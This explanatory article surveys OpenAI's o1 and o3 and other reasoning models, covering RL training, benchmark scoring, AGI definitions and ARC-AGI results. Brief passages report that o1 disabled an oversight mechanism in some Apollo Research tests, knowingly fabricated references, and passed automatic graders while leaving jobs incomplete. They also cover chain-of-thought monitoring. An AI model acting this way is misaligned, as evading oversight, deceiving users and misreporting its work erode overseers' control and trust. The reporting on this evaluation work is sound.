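# Reasoning models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Kimi and Grok as early milestones toward general intelligence

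## What a reasoning model is, and what counts as general intelligence

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of intermediate reasoning before it answers. OpenAI released an early version of o1, the first prominent reasoning model, on September 12, 2024. Over the next ten months, OpenAI released o3, and Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 3 and Grok 4. Two Chinese companies also released reasoning models in that period, DeepSeek with R1 and Moonshot AI with Kimi k1.5. These models did much better than earlier ones on mathematics, science and programming tests, and many people saw them as early steps toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means a machine that matches humans in the breadth and level of its abilities.

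*Thinking Beyond Tokens*, a July 2025 survey of AGI research (Qureshi, Sapkota et al., 2025), presents an academic version of that view. It lists DeepSeek, GPT-4, o1, OpenAI's DeepResearch tool and Grok 3 as systems that are beginning to solve problems creatively and plan for themselves, and describes them as showing "the first glimpses of general intelligence in machines." Its abstract is less optimistic, describing a similar group of models, including Grok 3 and DeepSeek, as "fundamentally limited" because they rely on predicting text one piece at a time and have no grounded agency.

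Both statements can be true, since a system may show traces of an ability that it mostly lacks. The "first glimpses" passage states the claim clearly but is weak evidence for it. It reports no measurements. It includes GPT-4, which is not a reasoning model, and leaves out Kimi. For DeepSeek, it cites the same work that the survey cites elsewhere for DeepSeek-V2, a model older than R1.

The survey's case for the limits is more developed. Qureshi and colleagues argue that text predictors lack persistent memory, causal understanding and contact with the physical world, and that larger models will not close these gaps because they come from the architecture. They add that further training after the prediction stage refines a model's behaviour without changing its architecture. Reasoning models are made through this kind of training, so the objection applies to them too. Judging it requires some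 idea of what text prediction is and what the newer training adds.

### Prediction, chains of thought and reinforcement learning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris". Developers train the model on a very large amount of text, adjusting its parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. They do this by minimising the sum of −log p(token t | tokens 1 to t−1) over the whole text. To write something, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

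A model with only this training is a base model. It continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions, as an exam paper would, instead of answering it. Developers therefore train it further. In instruction tuning, they show it requests paired with good replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare alternative replies, and developers turn their preferences into a score that guides the training. Qureshi and colleagues credit these methods with turning base models such as GPT into usable assistants such as ChatGPT.

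A chain of thought is the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer. A model that answers 17 × 24 immediately has to produce the right digits without writing any intermediate steps. If it first writes "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408", each step is easy, and later steps can use the earlier results. The term comes from work in 2022 in which researchers put step-by-step worked examples into the prompt and found that large models then did better on arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems. In a later method called Tree of Thoughts, the model explores several lines of reasoning, evaluates them and backtracks from the poor ones. Qureshi and colleagues report that this method raised GPT-4's success rate on one combinatorial puzzle from 4% with an ordinary chain of thought to 74%. GPT-4 was not retrained, so the whole gain came from using computing power better while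 answering.

Prompting draws on reasoning that a model can already produce. Reasoning models are also trained to improve their chain of thought through reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries a problem, receives a score, and is adjusted to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In simplified form, the model makes several attempts at a mathematics problem with a known answer, writing a chain of thought and a final answer each time. A program gives each attempt 1 if its final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters to favour the attempts that scored 1. Over many thousands of problems, habits of reasoning that tend to lead to right answers become more common.

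For a question x and an attempt y with reward r, the simplest version of the adjustment moves the parameters in the direction r · ∇ log p(y | x), averaged over many attempts. Here ∇ log p(y | x) is the gradient, the direction of change in the parameters that raises the probability of y fastest. With r = 1 the update makes the attempt more likely, and with r = 0 the attempt has no effect. Developers usually subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, from r so that worse-than-average attempts become less likely.

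A verifiable reward is a score that a program can compute, for example by matching a final answer or running code against a set of tests. Such a score is hard to dispute, and it lets developers train on very many attempts without paying people to judge them. But many things people want from a machine, such as a fair summary or a sensible business plan, have no answer key. Also, in the simplest version the program checks only the end result, so a lucky guess after faulty reasoning gets full marks.

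OpenAI has given only an outline of how it trained o1. Its announcement of the model, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), credits a large-scale RL algorithm with teaching o1 to recognise and correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones, and change approach when one is failing. It does not explain how OpenAI scored o1's attempts during training. *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, also calls RL the key to the breakthrough. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, describes o1 as the full realisation of the old prompt "let's think step by step", because OpenAI applied the idea both in training and when the model answers.

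Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while answering. A model can use more of it by writing a longer chain of thought, or by making many attempts and having some procedure pick one. OpenAI reports that o1's accuracy rose steadily with more RL during training and with more time spent on each answer. A reasoning model's score on a test therefore depends on how much test-time compute it uses. Unless otherwise noted, OpenAI's published figures for o1 come from the highest test-time compute setting.

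### How to read the scores

The simplest measure is pass@1, the chance that one attempt is right. Testers estimate it by running a model on each problem, often several times, and averaging the share of correct answers. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. Cons@k, short for consensus, is the chance that the most common final answer among k attempts is right.

Voting over many attempts raises accuracy when the right answer is the model's most common answer, and lowers it when a particular wrong answer is more common. Suppose a model reaches the right answer to a problem 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. Its pass@1 on that problem is 40%, but in 64 attempts the right answer gets about 26 votes and each wrong one about 6, so cons@64 is close to 100%. Now suppose the model is right 20% of the time, makes one particular mistake 30% of the time,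 and spreads the rest thinly over other answers. In 64 attempts, the mistake gets about 19 votes and the right answer about 13. The right answer wins only about one such vote in eight, which is worse than the 20% chance of a single attempt, and with a thousand attempts it would almost never win.

Both patterns may be visible in OpenAI's figures. On the mathematics examination AIME, o1 rises from 74.4% at pass@1 to 83.3% at cons@64. On the biology questions of the science test GPQA Diamond, it falls from 69.2% to 68.4%, a difference small enough to be chance. The format of the tests probably matters. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so wrong votes can be spread across many answers, whereas GPQA offers four options, so wrong votes are split among only three. A cons@64 score for one model is not comparable with a pass@1 score for another.

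Four tests recur in the announcements of these models. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a 15-problem exam for strong high-school students and a qualifier for the US mathematical olympiad. GPQA Diamond is a set of multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology that require doctoral-level expertise. Codeforces is a website for programming contests where competitors hold an Elo rating, which rises and falls with their results as in chess. Humanity's Last Exam collects expert-level questions from mathematics, the natural sciences and the humanities.

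All four set closed questions or well-specified tasks with checkable results. o1 did better than the PhD-holders whom OpenAI had recruited to take GPQA Diamond, but OpenAI warned that this made the model only better at some problems that a PhD should be able to solve, not more capable than a PhD in every respect. How far such results count toward general intelligence depends on what the term means.

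### What counts as AGI

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) reports that the physicist Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, and that the AI researcher Shane Legg coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper. The term has never had a settled meaning. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) notes that most company definitions compare a machine with "humans" without specifying whether that means the best person at a task, a random person or some average. Five accounts matter most for judging reasoning models.

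OpenAI's definition is economic. Its 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." To meet this standard, a system must act with little supervision and do better than people, not just as well, at most work that has economic value. The definition has also mattered in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (Goldman, 2024) describes terms under which OpenAI's board decides when the company has reached AGI, and Microsoft's licences cover only OpenAI technology from before that point.

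In July 2024, two months before o1, OpenAI gave its staff a separate scale of five levels, which Bloomberg obtained. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists them:

1. Chatbots, which converse in ordinary language
2. Reasoners, which solve problems at a human level
3. Agents, which take actions
4. Innovators, which aid in invention
5. Organizations, which do the work of an entire organisation

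OpenAI's leaders told staff that its systems were at level 1 and close to level 2. Goldman describes level 2 more fully, as a reasoner that does basic problem-solving as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools. She also notes that AGI does not appear on the scale, so reaching level 2 doesn't show how near AGI is.

Researchers at Google DeepMind, including Legg, had proposed a different set of levels the year before. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates a system on performance (how well it does a task compared with people) and generality (the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard). The comparison is with adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. To qualify for a level as a general system, a model must reach it on most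 cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Physical tasks are not required. The ratings depend on what a system can do, regardless of how it works or whether anyone has put it to use. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) supplies the thresholds for the top two levels in the table.

| Level | Name | Performance required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
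| 2 | Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3 | Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4 | Exceptional (formerly Virtuoso) | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5 | Superhuman | Better than all humans |

In September 2023 Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT and its rivals at level 1, "Emerging AGI", with competent performance on a few tasks such as short essays and simple code. They consider level 2, "Competent AGI", the closest match to what most earlier writers meant by AGI, and they place the definition in OpenAI's charter at level 4. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines AGI as level 2. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a system but disagree on whether it is AGI because they define the term differently.

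François Chollet, who devised the ARC puzzles, proposed in 2019 to measure how a system gets its skills. In Fletcher and Khan's summary, he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, because a developer can get high performance on almost any task with enough data or narrow optimisation. If two programs get the same score on an unfamiliar kind of puzzle, one after a million worked examples and the other after three, the second is far more intelligent by Chollet's standard. A general intelligence would then be a system that picks up new tasks with little preparation.

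The most detailed standard of the five takes its measure from the psychology of human intelligence. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, call a system an AGI if it matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult." To make that testable they turn to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built up from a century of statistical work on ability tests. From it they take ten abilities:

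- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning, which means solving novel problems that learned routines do not cover
- working memory
- storage of new long-term memories
- retrieval from long-term memory, including the avoidance of made-up facts
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed at simple tasks

Each ability is worth 10% of a total score, and a score of 100% counts as AGI. A system with full marks on nine abilities and nothing on the tenth would score 90% and would not qualify. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills. They also distinguish their standard from economic ones such as OpenAI's, because the score does not directly predict how many jobs a system could do.

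Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, have since made a similar list of ten faculties, including attention, metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking) and social cognition. They propose comparing a system with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, and reporting a profile of its strengths and weaknesses rather than a single number.

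### What "early milestone" asserts

Calling one of the models of 2024 and 2025 an early milestone toward AGI means claiming that it brought a real gain in ability, that the gain lies on a path to AGI, and that later systems build on it. Some of these claims could be true of a model while others are false.

A gain is real if the model can do something that earlier models could not. A higher score doesn't necessarily show this, because scores also rise when test questions have leaked into the training data, when a company compares its model's most common answer across 64 attempts with a rival's single attempt, or when it uses far more computing power on each answer. This makes fresh questions and outside testers valuable. Burnell and colleagues ask for private test sets that no developer has seen and an independent third party to audit the tasks and results.

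Whether the gain lies on a path to AGI is harder to establish. Machines have surpassed people at single tasks for decades without coming nearer to general intelligence. Fletcher and Khan cite Google's search engine, which has recalled facts better than any person for at least ten years, though nobody calls it an AGI. The answer also depends on the definition. Under OpenAI's, better mathematics and programming count to the extent that they let a system do paid work. Hendrycks and colleagues count them as part of their list, and Chollet would count them only if the model has become quicker at learning things it was not prepared for. Fletcher and Khan would stop calling models milestones altogether, because researchers still disagree about what general intelligence is. That objection has force, but it is much weaker against someone who says which definition they are using. Even then, nobody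 can confirm that a path leads to AGI before someone has built one. Until that happens, the only evidence is indirect and comes from checking whether the gains spread beyond the subjects in which developers trained the model, and whether the known weaknesses shrink from one generation to the next.

The claim that later systems build on these models is the easiest to check because it is historical. It holds if the leading systems of 2026 still owe their abilities to RL on long chains of thought rather than to some other method. The best evidence is a company's published account of how it trained its model, but companies differ greatly in how much they publish.

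## OpenAI o1: a model trained to think longer

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, and o1-mini, a smaller, cheaper model. The full o1 came out on December 5. The September announcement gave scores for both o1-preview and the unfinished o1, so some of the best-known figures are for a model the public could not yet use.

### What OpenAI disclosed and withheld

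OpenAI claimed that o1 improves with more RL and with more time per answer, and supported this with two graphs of the model's single-attempt accuracy on the AIME. One plots accuracy against the computing power used for RL, and the other against the computing power used for each answer.

Both graphs have a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which equal steps to the right multiply the computing power by the same factor. A straight line on such a graph means that accuracy ≈ a + b · log(computing power), so each doubling of computing power adds the same number of percentage points. If a doubling adds 5 points, going from 40% to 60% takes four doublings, or 16 times as much computing power. Reaching 80% takes 256 times the original amount.

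Until then, developers had improved language models mainly by training larger ones on more text. The graphs suggested two more ways to improve them. OpenAI wrote that the constraints on this approach "differ substantially" from those on ordinary text training, but didn't explain how. The graphs cover only one exam, though, on which a program can check every answer, and OpenAI showed no such graph for tasks without an answer key.

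OpenAI did not publish o1's RL algorithm, its training problems, its size or the amount of computing power used. OpenAI (2024), in the *o1 System Card*, its safety report on the full model, describes the training data only by broad type: public web data and scientific literature, paywalled archives and other data from partners, and datasets made in-house. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, speculated that o1 was a modified GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, with an extra phase of RL, and that it might also try several chains of thought before choosing one. DeepSeek published the first detailed recipe for a comparable model in January 2025.

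OpenAI also hid the chain of thought. Users see the answer and a model-written summary of the reasoning. OpenAI's main argument was that it might later want to check the reasoning for signs that the model was manipulating a user. It argued that such checks would work only if the model could write its reasoning in unaltered form. OpenAI therefore could not train the chain of thought to comply with its policies, and it did not want to show users reasoning without that training. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage.

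The monitoring argument is a reason not to train the chain of thought to comply with policy, but it does not explain why researchers should not see it. It also depends on the written reasoning reflecting how the model reaches its answer, which remains an open question. OpenAI tested a simple monitor by having GPT-4o check about 102,000 of o1-preview's responses, along with their chains of thought, for deception. The monitor flagged 0.17% of them. In about a quarter of those cases, the chain of thought indicated that the model had knowingly made something up, usually a reference. Outside researchers could not do similar work because they could count the hidden tokens but not read them. Valmeekam and colleagues complained that they had to pay for these tokens.

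### Scores, and what extra attempts buy

The table gives single-attempt scores from the September announcement and Codeforces ratings, for which OpenAI allowed 10 submissions per problem. MATH is a collection of competition problems, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| MATH | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% |
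| GPQA Diamond | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| MMLU | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% |
| Codeforces rating | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |

The gains are largest in competition mathematics and programming. They are smallest on MMLU, where GPT-4o's score left little room for improvement and o1 did slightly worse than o1-preview. The main text of OpenAI's announcement gives GPT-4o's AIME score as 12% (1.8 of 15 problems), but the appendix lists 9.3% for one attempt and 13.4% for a vote among 64 attempts. OpenAI does not explain the difference, which is small compared with o1's lead.

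o1's 74% on the AIME with one attempt per problem amounts to 11.1 problems on average, and its 83% with a vote of 64 amounts to 12.5. When OpenAI made 1,000 attempts and ranked them with a learned scoring function, which is a program trained to rate attempts, the score reached 93%, or 13.9 problems.

The model reaches 74% through its training and a long chain of thought. Voting raises the score by 1.4 problems but requires 64 times as many attempts. Unlike a vote, a scoring function can pick out a right answer that few attempts reached, and using one added another 1.4 problems with about 16 times as many attempts again. OpenAI's claim that o1 "places among the top 500 students in the US" is based on the score of 13.9, so it describes the model together with 1,000 attempts and a method for choosing among them.

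An experiment with the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, isolates the effect of extra attempts more clearly. OpenAI trained o1 further on programming and gave the resulting model ten hours to solve six problems, with up to 50 submissions for each, under the same conditions as the human contestants. The model wrote many more than 50 candidate programs per problem, and OpenAI's software chose which to submit, using the contest's public test cases, tests the model had written and a learned scoring function.

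| How the programs were submitted | Points |
|---|---|
| 50 per problem, chosen at random | 156 |
| 50 per problem, chosen by the selection method | 213 |
| 10,000 per problem, with no selection method | 362 |

The score of 213 put the model in the 49th percentile of contestants, and 362 is above the gold medal threshold. The same model produced all three scores. Good selection added 57 points, and allowing 10,000 submissions added far more, because solutions that the model finds only rarely could then count. If a model solves a problem with probability p in one attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.001, that chance is about 5% for 50 attempts and 99.995% for 10,000.

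The 10,000 submissions raised the score to 362 only because the contest's grader could identify the correct ones. Human contestants don't get that many tries, so 213 is the fair score to compare with theirs. The higher score reflects what the model could produce at least once, provided something else could pick it out. Good tests can do this for programs, but most work has no equivalent check.

Search still depends on skill, since extra attempts don't help on a problem that a model never solves. Some evidence also suggests that o1's training did more than repeated sampling can. *A Comparative Study on Reasoning Patterns of OpenAI's o1 Model* (2024) compares o1 with four earlier ways of using more computing power while answering, on mathematics, programming and commonsense tasks. These included best-of-N, in which a model writes N answers and a reward model picks the best, and Self-Refine,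 in which a model revises its own answer. o1 did better on most tasks. Best-of-N brought only limited gains, partly because it depended on how well the reward model could judge.

### How far the gains spread

OpenAI's own evidence on the breadth of o1's abilities is mixed. In September it had human trainers compare anonymous replies from o1-preview and GPT-4o to difficult, open-ended requests in many fields. The trainers preferred o1-preview by a large margin in data analysis, programming and mathematics, but did not prefer it on some natural-language tasks. OpenAI concluded that the model was "not well-suited for all use cases".

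Tests in languages other than English were more favourable to o1. For the system card, OpenAI had MMLU professionally translated into 14 languages. o1 scored higher than GPT-4o in all of them, with the widest gap in Yoruba, where o1 scored 75% and GPT-4o scored 62%. The subjects were the same as in English, so the gain was across languages rather than kinds of work.

The results were weaker on long tasks that a model has to carry out by itself. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, o1-preview solved 41.3% and the full o1 solved 40.9%, although OpenAI's reported AIME score had risen by 30 points between the two models. OpenAI also set the models practical jobs such as installing another language model on a server. They sometimes passed the automatic grader, but OpenAI inspected those runs by hand, found major parts of each job missing, and did not count any of them as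 successes. In several runs, the model had installed an easier language model than the one in the instructions.

METR, a nonprofit that assesses whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, tested an earlier version of o1 on multi-step computer tasks. The result depended heavily on the harness, the software around the model that gives it instructions and tools. With a simple harness, o1 appeared to do worse than a publicly available model. With an adapted harness, which included choosing among six options at each step, it did about as well as people who had two hours per task. METR thought even the better result understated o1's abilities, because it attributed about 70% of the failures to probably spurious causes, such as misuse of the tools.

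OpenAI rated the full o1 a "medium" risk overall, with "medium" ratings for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and "low" ratings for cybersecurity and autonomy. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found that o1 tried to disable an oversight mechanism in 5% of test runs that pushed it strongly toward a conflicting goal. Apollo judged that such behaviour was unlikely to lead to a catastrophe because o1 did not seem capable enough of acting on its own.

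### Early tests by outside researchers

The main outside tests from the autumn of 2024 used o1-preview, so they may understate what the full model could do. In the broadest, *Evaluation of OpenAI o1*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave the model 27 kinds of task, including medical diagnosis, chip design, translation and art education. They concluded that the results showed "significant progress towards artificial general intelligence", but noted that the model made occasional errors on simple problems and had difficulty with very abstract logic puzzles.

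Many of the samples were too small to support precise claims. The 83.3% success rate in competitive programming comes from three contests on the website LeetCode, with four problems each. The model solved 10 of the 12 problems, with three tries allowed at each, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 98%. For radiology, Zhong and colleagues used 10 reports from a hospital's collection of 317,339. They scored the model's versions by how many words and phrases they shared with the doctors' reports, but a report can share most of its words with a correct one and still give the wrong diagnosis. The translation test had five Cherokee sentences. The study is therefore better evidence of the range of work o1-preview could attempt than of how well it did any one kind. The survey *Towards Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also reports near-perfect scores on a Dutch school-leaving exam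 in mathematics.

Valmeekam and colleagues, at Arizona State University, tested planning in depth. Their test, PlanBench, includes 600 problems about rearranging stacks of three to five blocks, each solvable in 2 to 16 steps. Standard language models had made slow progress on it since 2022. o1-preview solved 97.8% of these problems, compared with 62.6% for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the best standard model, and 35.5% for GPT-4o.

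They then disguised the same problems by changing the words but not the logic. A planner that worked only from the rules would do equally well on both versions. o1-preview solved 52.8% of the disguised problems, while no standard model had reached 5%. Because that disguise had been public for some time and might have been in the training data, Valmeekam and colleagues made a new one from random strings, with the rules fully specified in a formal planning language. o1-preview solved 37.3% of these problems, while earlier models had solved none. The model had evidently gained some ability to plan from unfamiliar rules, but much of its near-perfect score on the original problems depended on familiar words.

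o1-preview also did much worse on longer problems. On 110 undisguised problems with 6 to 20 blocks and solutions of at least 20 steps, it solved 23.6%, mostly those that needed fewer than 28 steps. The number of hidden reasoning tokens levelled off on harder problems, so a limit on the length of its reasoning may have lowered its score. When Valmeekam and colleagues made 100 of the short problems impossible, o1-preview recognised this in 27 cases and produced a full but invalid plan in 54. In the other 19 it returned an empty plan without explanation.

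o1-preview also cost $42.12 per 100 problems, compared with $0.65 for GPT-4o. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 600 problems on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each. However, it needs someone to write each problem in formal terms first, whereas o1-preview is a general model not built for planning.

A follow-up paper, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), found the same pattern on problems about transporting goods. o1-preview solved 94% of the ordinary versions and 52% of the disguised ones. Pairing the o1 models with a separate program that checks each plan improved the results and guaranteed that any plan the combined system accepted was correct. Reliable checking had also made the model considerably more useful in the programming olympiad.

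In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) asked whether o1 still showed traces of its training in text prediction. One of their tests used shift ciphers, which move each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The decoding steps are the same for any message, so how likely the text is should make no difference. But o1-preview decoded 92% of the messages correctly when the answer was highly probable text and 47% when it was highly improbable. It also tended to use more reasoning tokens on improbable answers, in this task and in three others.

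The results for unusual tasks were better. Earlier models were much more reliable at forming an acronym from the first letters of a list of words than from the second letters, a rarer request. o1-preview scored 100% on the common version and 99.9% on the rare one. But the gap returned on harder material. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview was substantially better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse. McCoy and colleagues concluded that training for reasoning can reduce this sensitivity to probability but may not remove it. Shunyu Yao, one of the five researchers, worked at OpenAI, though they state that he finished the underlying project before joining.

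These findings partly support the view that training on text prediction leaves language models with lasting limits. The weakness persisted in o1-preview, but it was milder than in earlier models, and a test of one model cannot show whether more RL would eliminate it.

### The claim that o1 was already AGI

On December 6, 2024, the day after the full release, OpenAI employee Vahid Kazemi wrote on X that in his opinion "we have already achieved AGI" and that o1 made this even clearer. Windows Central and Al-Sibai's *OpenAI Employee Says They've "Already Achieved AGI"* both reported the post. Kazemi conceded that OpenAI's models were not better than every human at every task, but he considered them "better than most humans at most tasks". He also answered the objection that language models only follow recipes. He argued that nobody can really explain what a network with a trillion parameters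 can learn, and that the scientific method is itself a recipe of observing, hypothesising and verifying.

Al-Sibai called his concession a "fairly massive caveat". *Have We Achieved General AI* (2024), a blog post from December 9, treats the claim as the latest round in a controversy that will probably take a long time to settle.

Kazemi's point about recipes is a reason not to rule out AGI in language models on principle, but it is not evidence that o1 had reached it. His standard is also lower than similar ones. Google DeepMind's "Competent AGI" requires a system to match the median adult who has the relevant skill, whereas Kazemi's "most humans" includes people who have never learned the task. OpenAI's charter requires a "highly autonomous" system, and OpenAI had rated o1 "low" for autonomy the day before. Even by his own standard, Kazemi's claim went beyond the evidence, because nobody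 had compared o1 with people on anything close to most tasks.

In a *Deprecation notice* to developers, OpenAI said it would shut down o1 on October 23, 2026 in its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models. By mid-November, OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns no longer included o1, which fits with the shutdown having gone ahead. OpenAI never released o1's parameters, so researchers who want to repeat the early tests now depend on the company for access.

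## OpenAI o3 and the ARC-AGI test

OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, 2024, fifteen days after the full release of o1. It skipped the name o2 to avoid a trademark conflict with the mobile phone company O2. At first only safety researchers could apply to use the model. OpenAI released a smaller version, o3-mini, on January 31, 2025, and o3 itself on April 16.

Simon Willison's *Live blog* (2024), a software developer's notes on the announcement, records the scores that OpenAI presented. o3 scored 96.7% on the AIME and 87.7% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 83.3% and 78.0% for o1. Its Codeforces rating was 2,727, compared with 1,891 for o1. The AIME comparison probably doesn't use single attempts, because o1 had previously scored 83.3% with a vote among 64 attempts. *OpenAI's o3* (2024), an article in the newsletter Interconnects, reports that the Codeforces rating also relied on a vote, among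 an undisclosed number of attempts.

Most of the excitement was about another test, ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles on which standard language models had made almost no progress since 2020.

### What the puzzles test

François Chollet introduced the puzzles in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

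One of the public puzzles shows pairs of grids. In the first grid of each pair, green lines on a black background form closed loops in some places. The second grid is identical except that the cells inside the loops are yellow. Most people quickly see that the rule is to fill in the enclosed areas. A language model receives each grid as rows of digits, with each digit representing a colour, so it has to work out from text which cells a loop encloses.

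Because Chollet measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, his test has to limit how much prior knowledge and practice can help. In the abstract of his 2019 paper, which Interconnects quotes, he says he built the puzzles on knowledge as close as possible to what people are born with. That knowledge includes the idea of an object, counting and simple geometry. Each puzzle also has its own rule, so memorising the answers to old puzzles helps little with new ones.

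The early results fitted this reasoning. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, although it knew far more. But the puzzles did not measure learning alone. In *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024), Chollet acknowledges that brute-force programs had scored up to 50% years earlier by trying large numbers of possible rules.

Grid size also affects scores. In *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, the blogger anokas took 39 puzzles that o1-mini had solved on its first try and duplicated every row and column. The rules stayed essentially the same, but o1-mini solved only 8 of the enlarged versions. Low scores may therefore partly reflect difficulty reading large grids, and a later model may score higher partly because it reads grids better.

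### The result of December 20, 2024

ARC Prize tested o3 on 100 unpublished "semi-private" puzzles and 400 public ones. It ran the model with two amounts of computing power, as OpenAI directed.

| Puzzles | 6 attempts each | 1,024 attempts each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| 400 public | 82.8% | 91.5% |

The larger run used about 172 times as much computing power as the smaller one and scored 11.8 percentage points higher on the semi-private puzzles. With only 100 puzzles, the smaller run's 75.7% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, which is small compared with its lead over GPT-4o's 5%. But Interconnects quotes a list by Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, that includes intermediate scores of 32% for o1 at its high setting and about 50% for o1 pro, a version that uses more computing power.

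ARC Prize accepted the 75.7% score for its public leaderboard, where entries could cost at most $10,000 to run. Neither result qualified for its million-dollar prize, which required open-source code, a cheaper system and a score of 85% on a separate, fully private set of puzzles.

The cost of the run is uncertain because OpenAI had not set a price for o3, so ARC Prize used other models' prices. Willison's *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (2024) gives the original figure as $6,677 for the 400 public puzzles with 6 attempts, or about $17 each. By mid-2025, ARC Prize listed the semi-private run at $200 per puzzle, using the price of o1 pro. It now lists that run at $26 per puzzle, using the price of o3-pro, although the amount of work the model did has not changed. It lists the run with 1,024 attempts at $4,560 per puzzle. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

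### Training on the public puzzles

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training set, about 300 puzzles. OpenAI shared no further details. ARC Prize marked the scores as "tuned" and said it had not tested a version without this training, so it could not tell how much the training had helped.

ARC Prize publishes the training puzzles for developers to use and keeps them separate from the semi-private ones, so training o3 on them was not cheating in the ordinary sense. But practice matters more here than on most tests because Chollet's definition of intelligence discounts skill gained through practice. Three hundred puzzles can teach a model how the grids work and what kinds of rules their designers like, which is help that a person seeing the puzzles for the first time doesn't have. The training also weakens the comparison with GPT-4o, unless OpenAI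 had prepared that model in the same way.

OpenAI said that it had not trained the o3 it released in April 2025 directly on the puzzles. The model still scored 60.8% at its high setting, almost twice o1's 32%, so most of o3's lead over o1 probably didn't depend on direct training. The comparison is imperfect, since the released model differed in other ways and had probably seen some of the puzzles on the public internet.

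### Search, or more of the same?

Chollet thought o3 worked in a new way. He described an ordinary language model as a store of small programs absorbed from human text. A prompt retrieves one, and the model applies it. This works well for familiar tasks but fails when a task requires a combination of programs that the model has not stored. Chollet guessed that o3 builds such combinations by searching through many possible chains of thought while a second model judges which ones are promising. He compared this to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which explores possible moves before it chooses one. He concluded that "architecture is everything" and that making GPT-4 larger would never have produced these scores.

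He presented the mechanism as speculation, and Interconnects disputed it. According to Interconnects, a single model trained with RL writes one long chain of thought, and the software runs the model 6 or 1,024 times and submits the most common answer. Repeated attempts could explain the cost, which had made a hidden search seem plausible. At o1's price of $60 per million tokens, roughly $5,000 per puzzle meant about 80 million tokens, far too many for one chain of thought. Divided among 1,024 attempts, that is about 78,000 tokens each, which a reasoning model could write. ARC Prize's token counts suggest about 55,000 per attempt.

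The same counts also give about 55,000 tokens per attempt in the smaller run, so the model made more attempts in the larger run rather than thinking longer about each one. This supports Interconnects' account, but it doesn't show whether a vote or a judging model picked the final answer. OpenAI also said that o3 further scaled up the RL behind o1. If that was the only change from o1, o3's success shows how far the existing method could go, and Chollet's conclusion about architecture does not follow.

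### Was o3 AGI?

Chollet called o3 "a genuine breakthrough" in adapting to new tasks, but he did not think it was AGI. Even with 1,024 attempts, it left about 9% of the public set unsolved, including some puzzles that people find very easy. Early tests also suggested that o3 might score under 30% on the next version, ARC-AGI-2, while a smart person would score over 95% without training. Chollet argued that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

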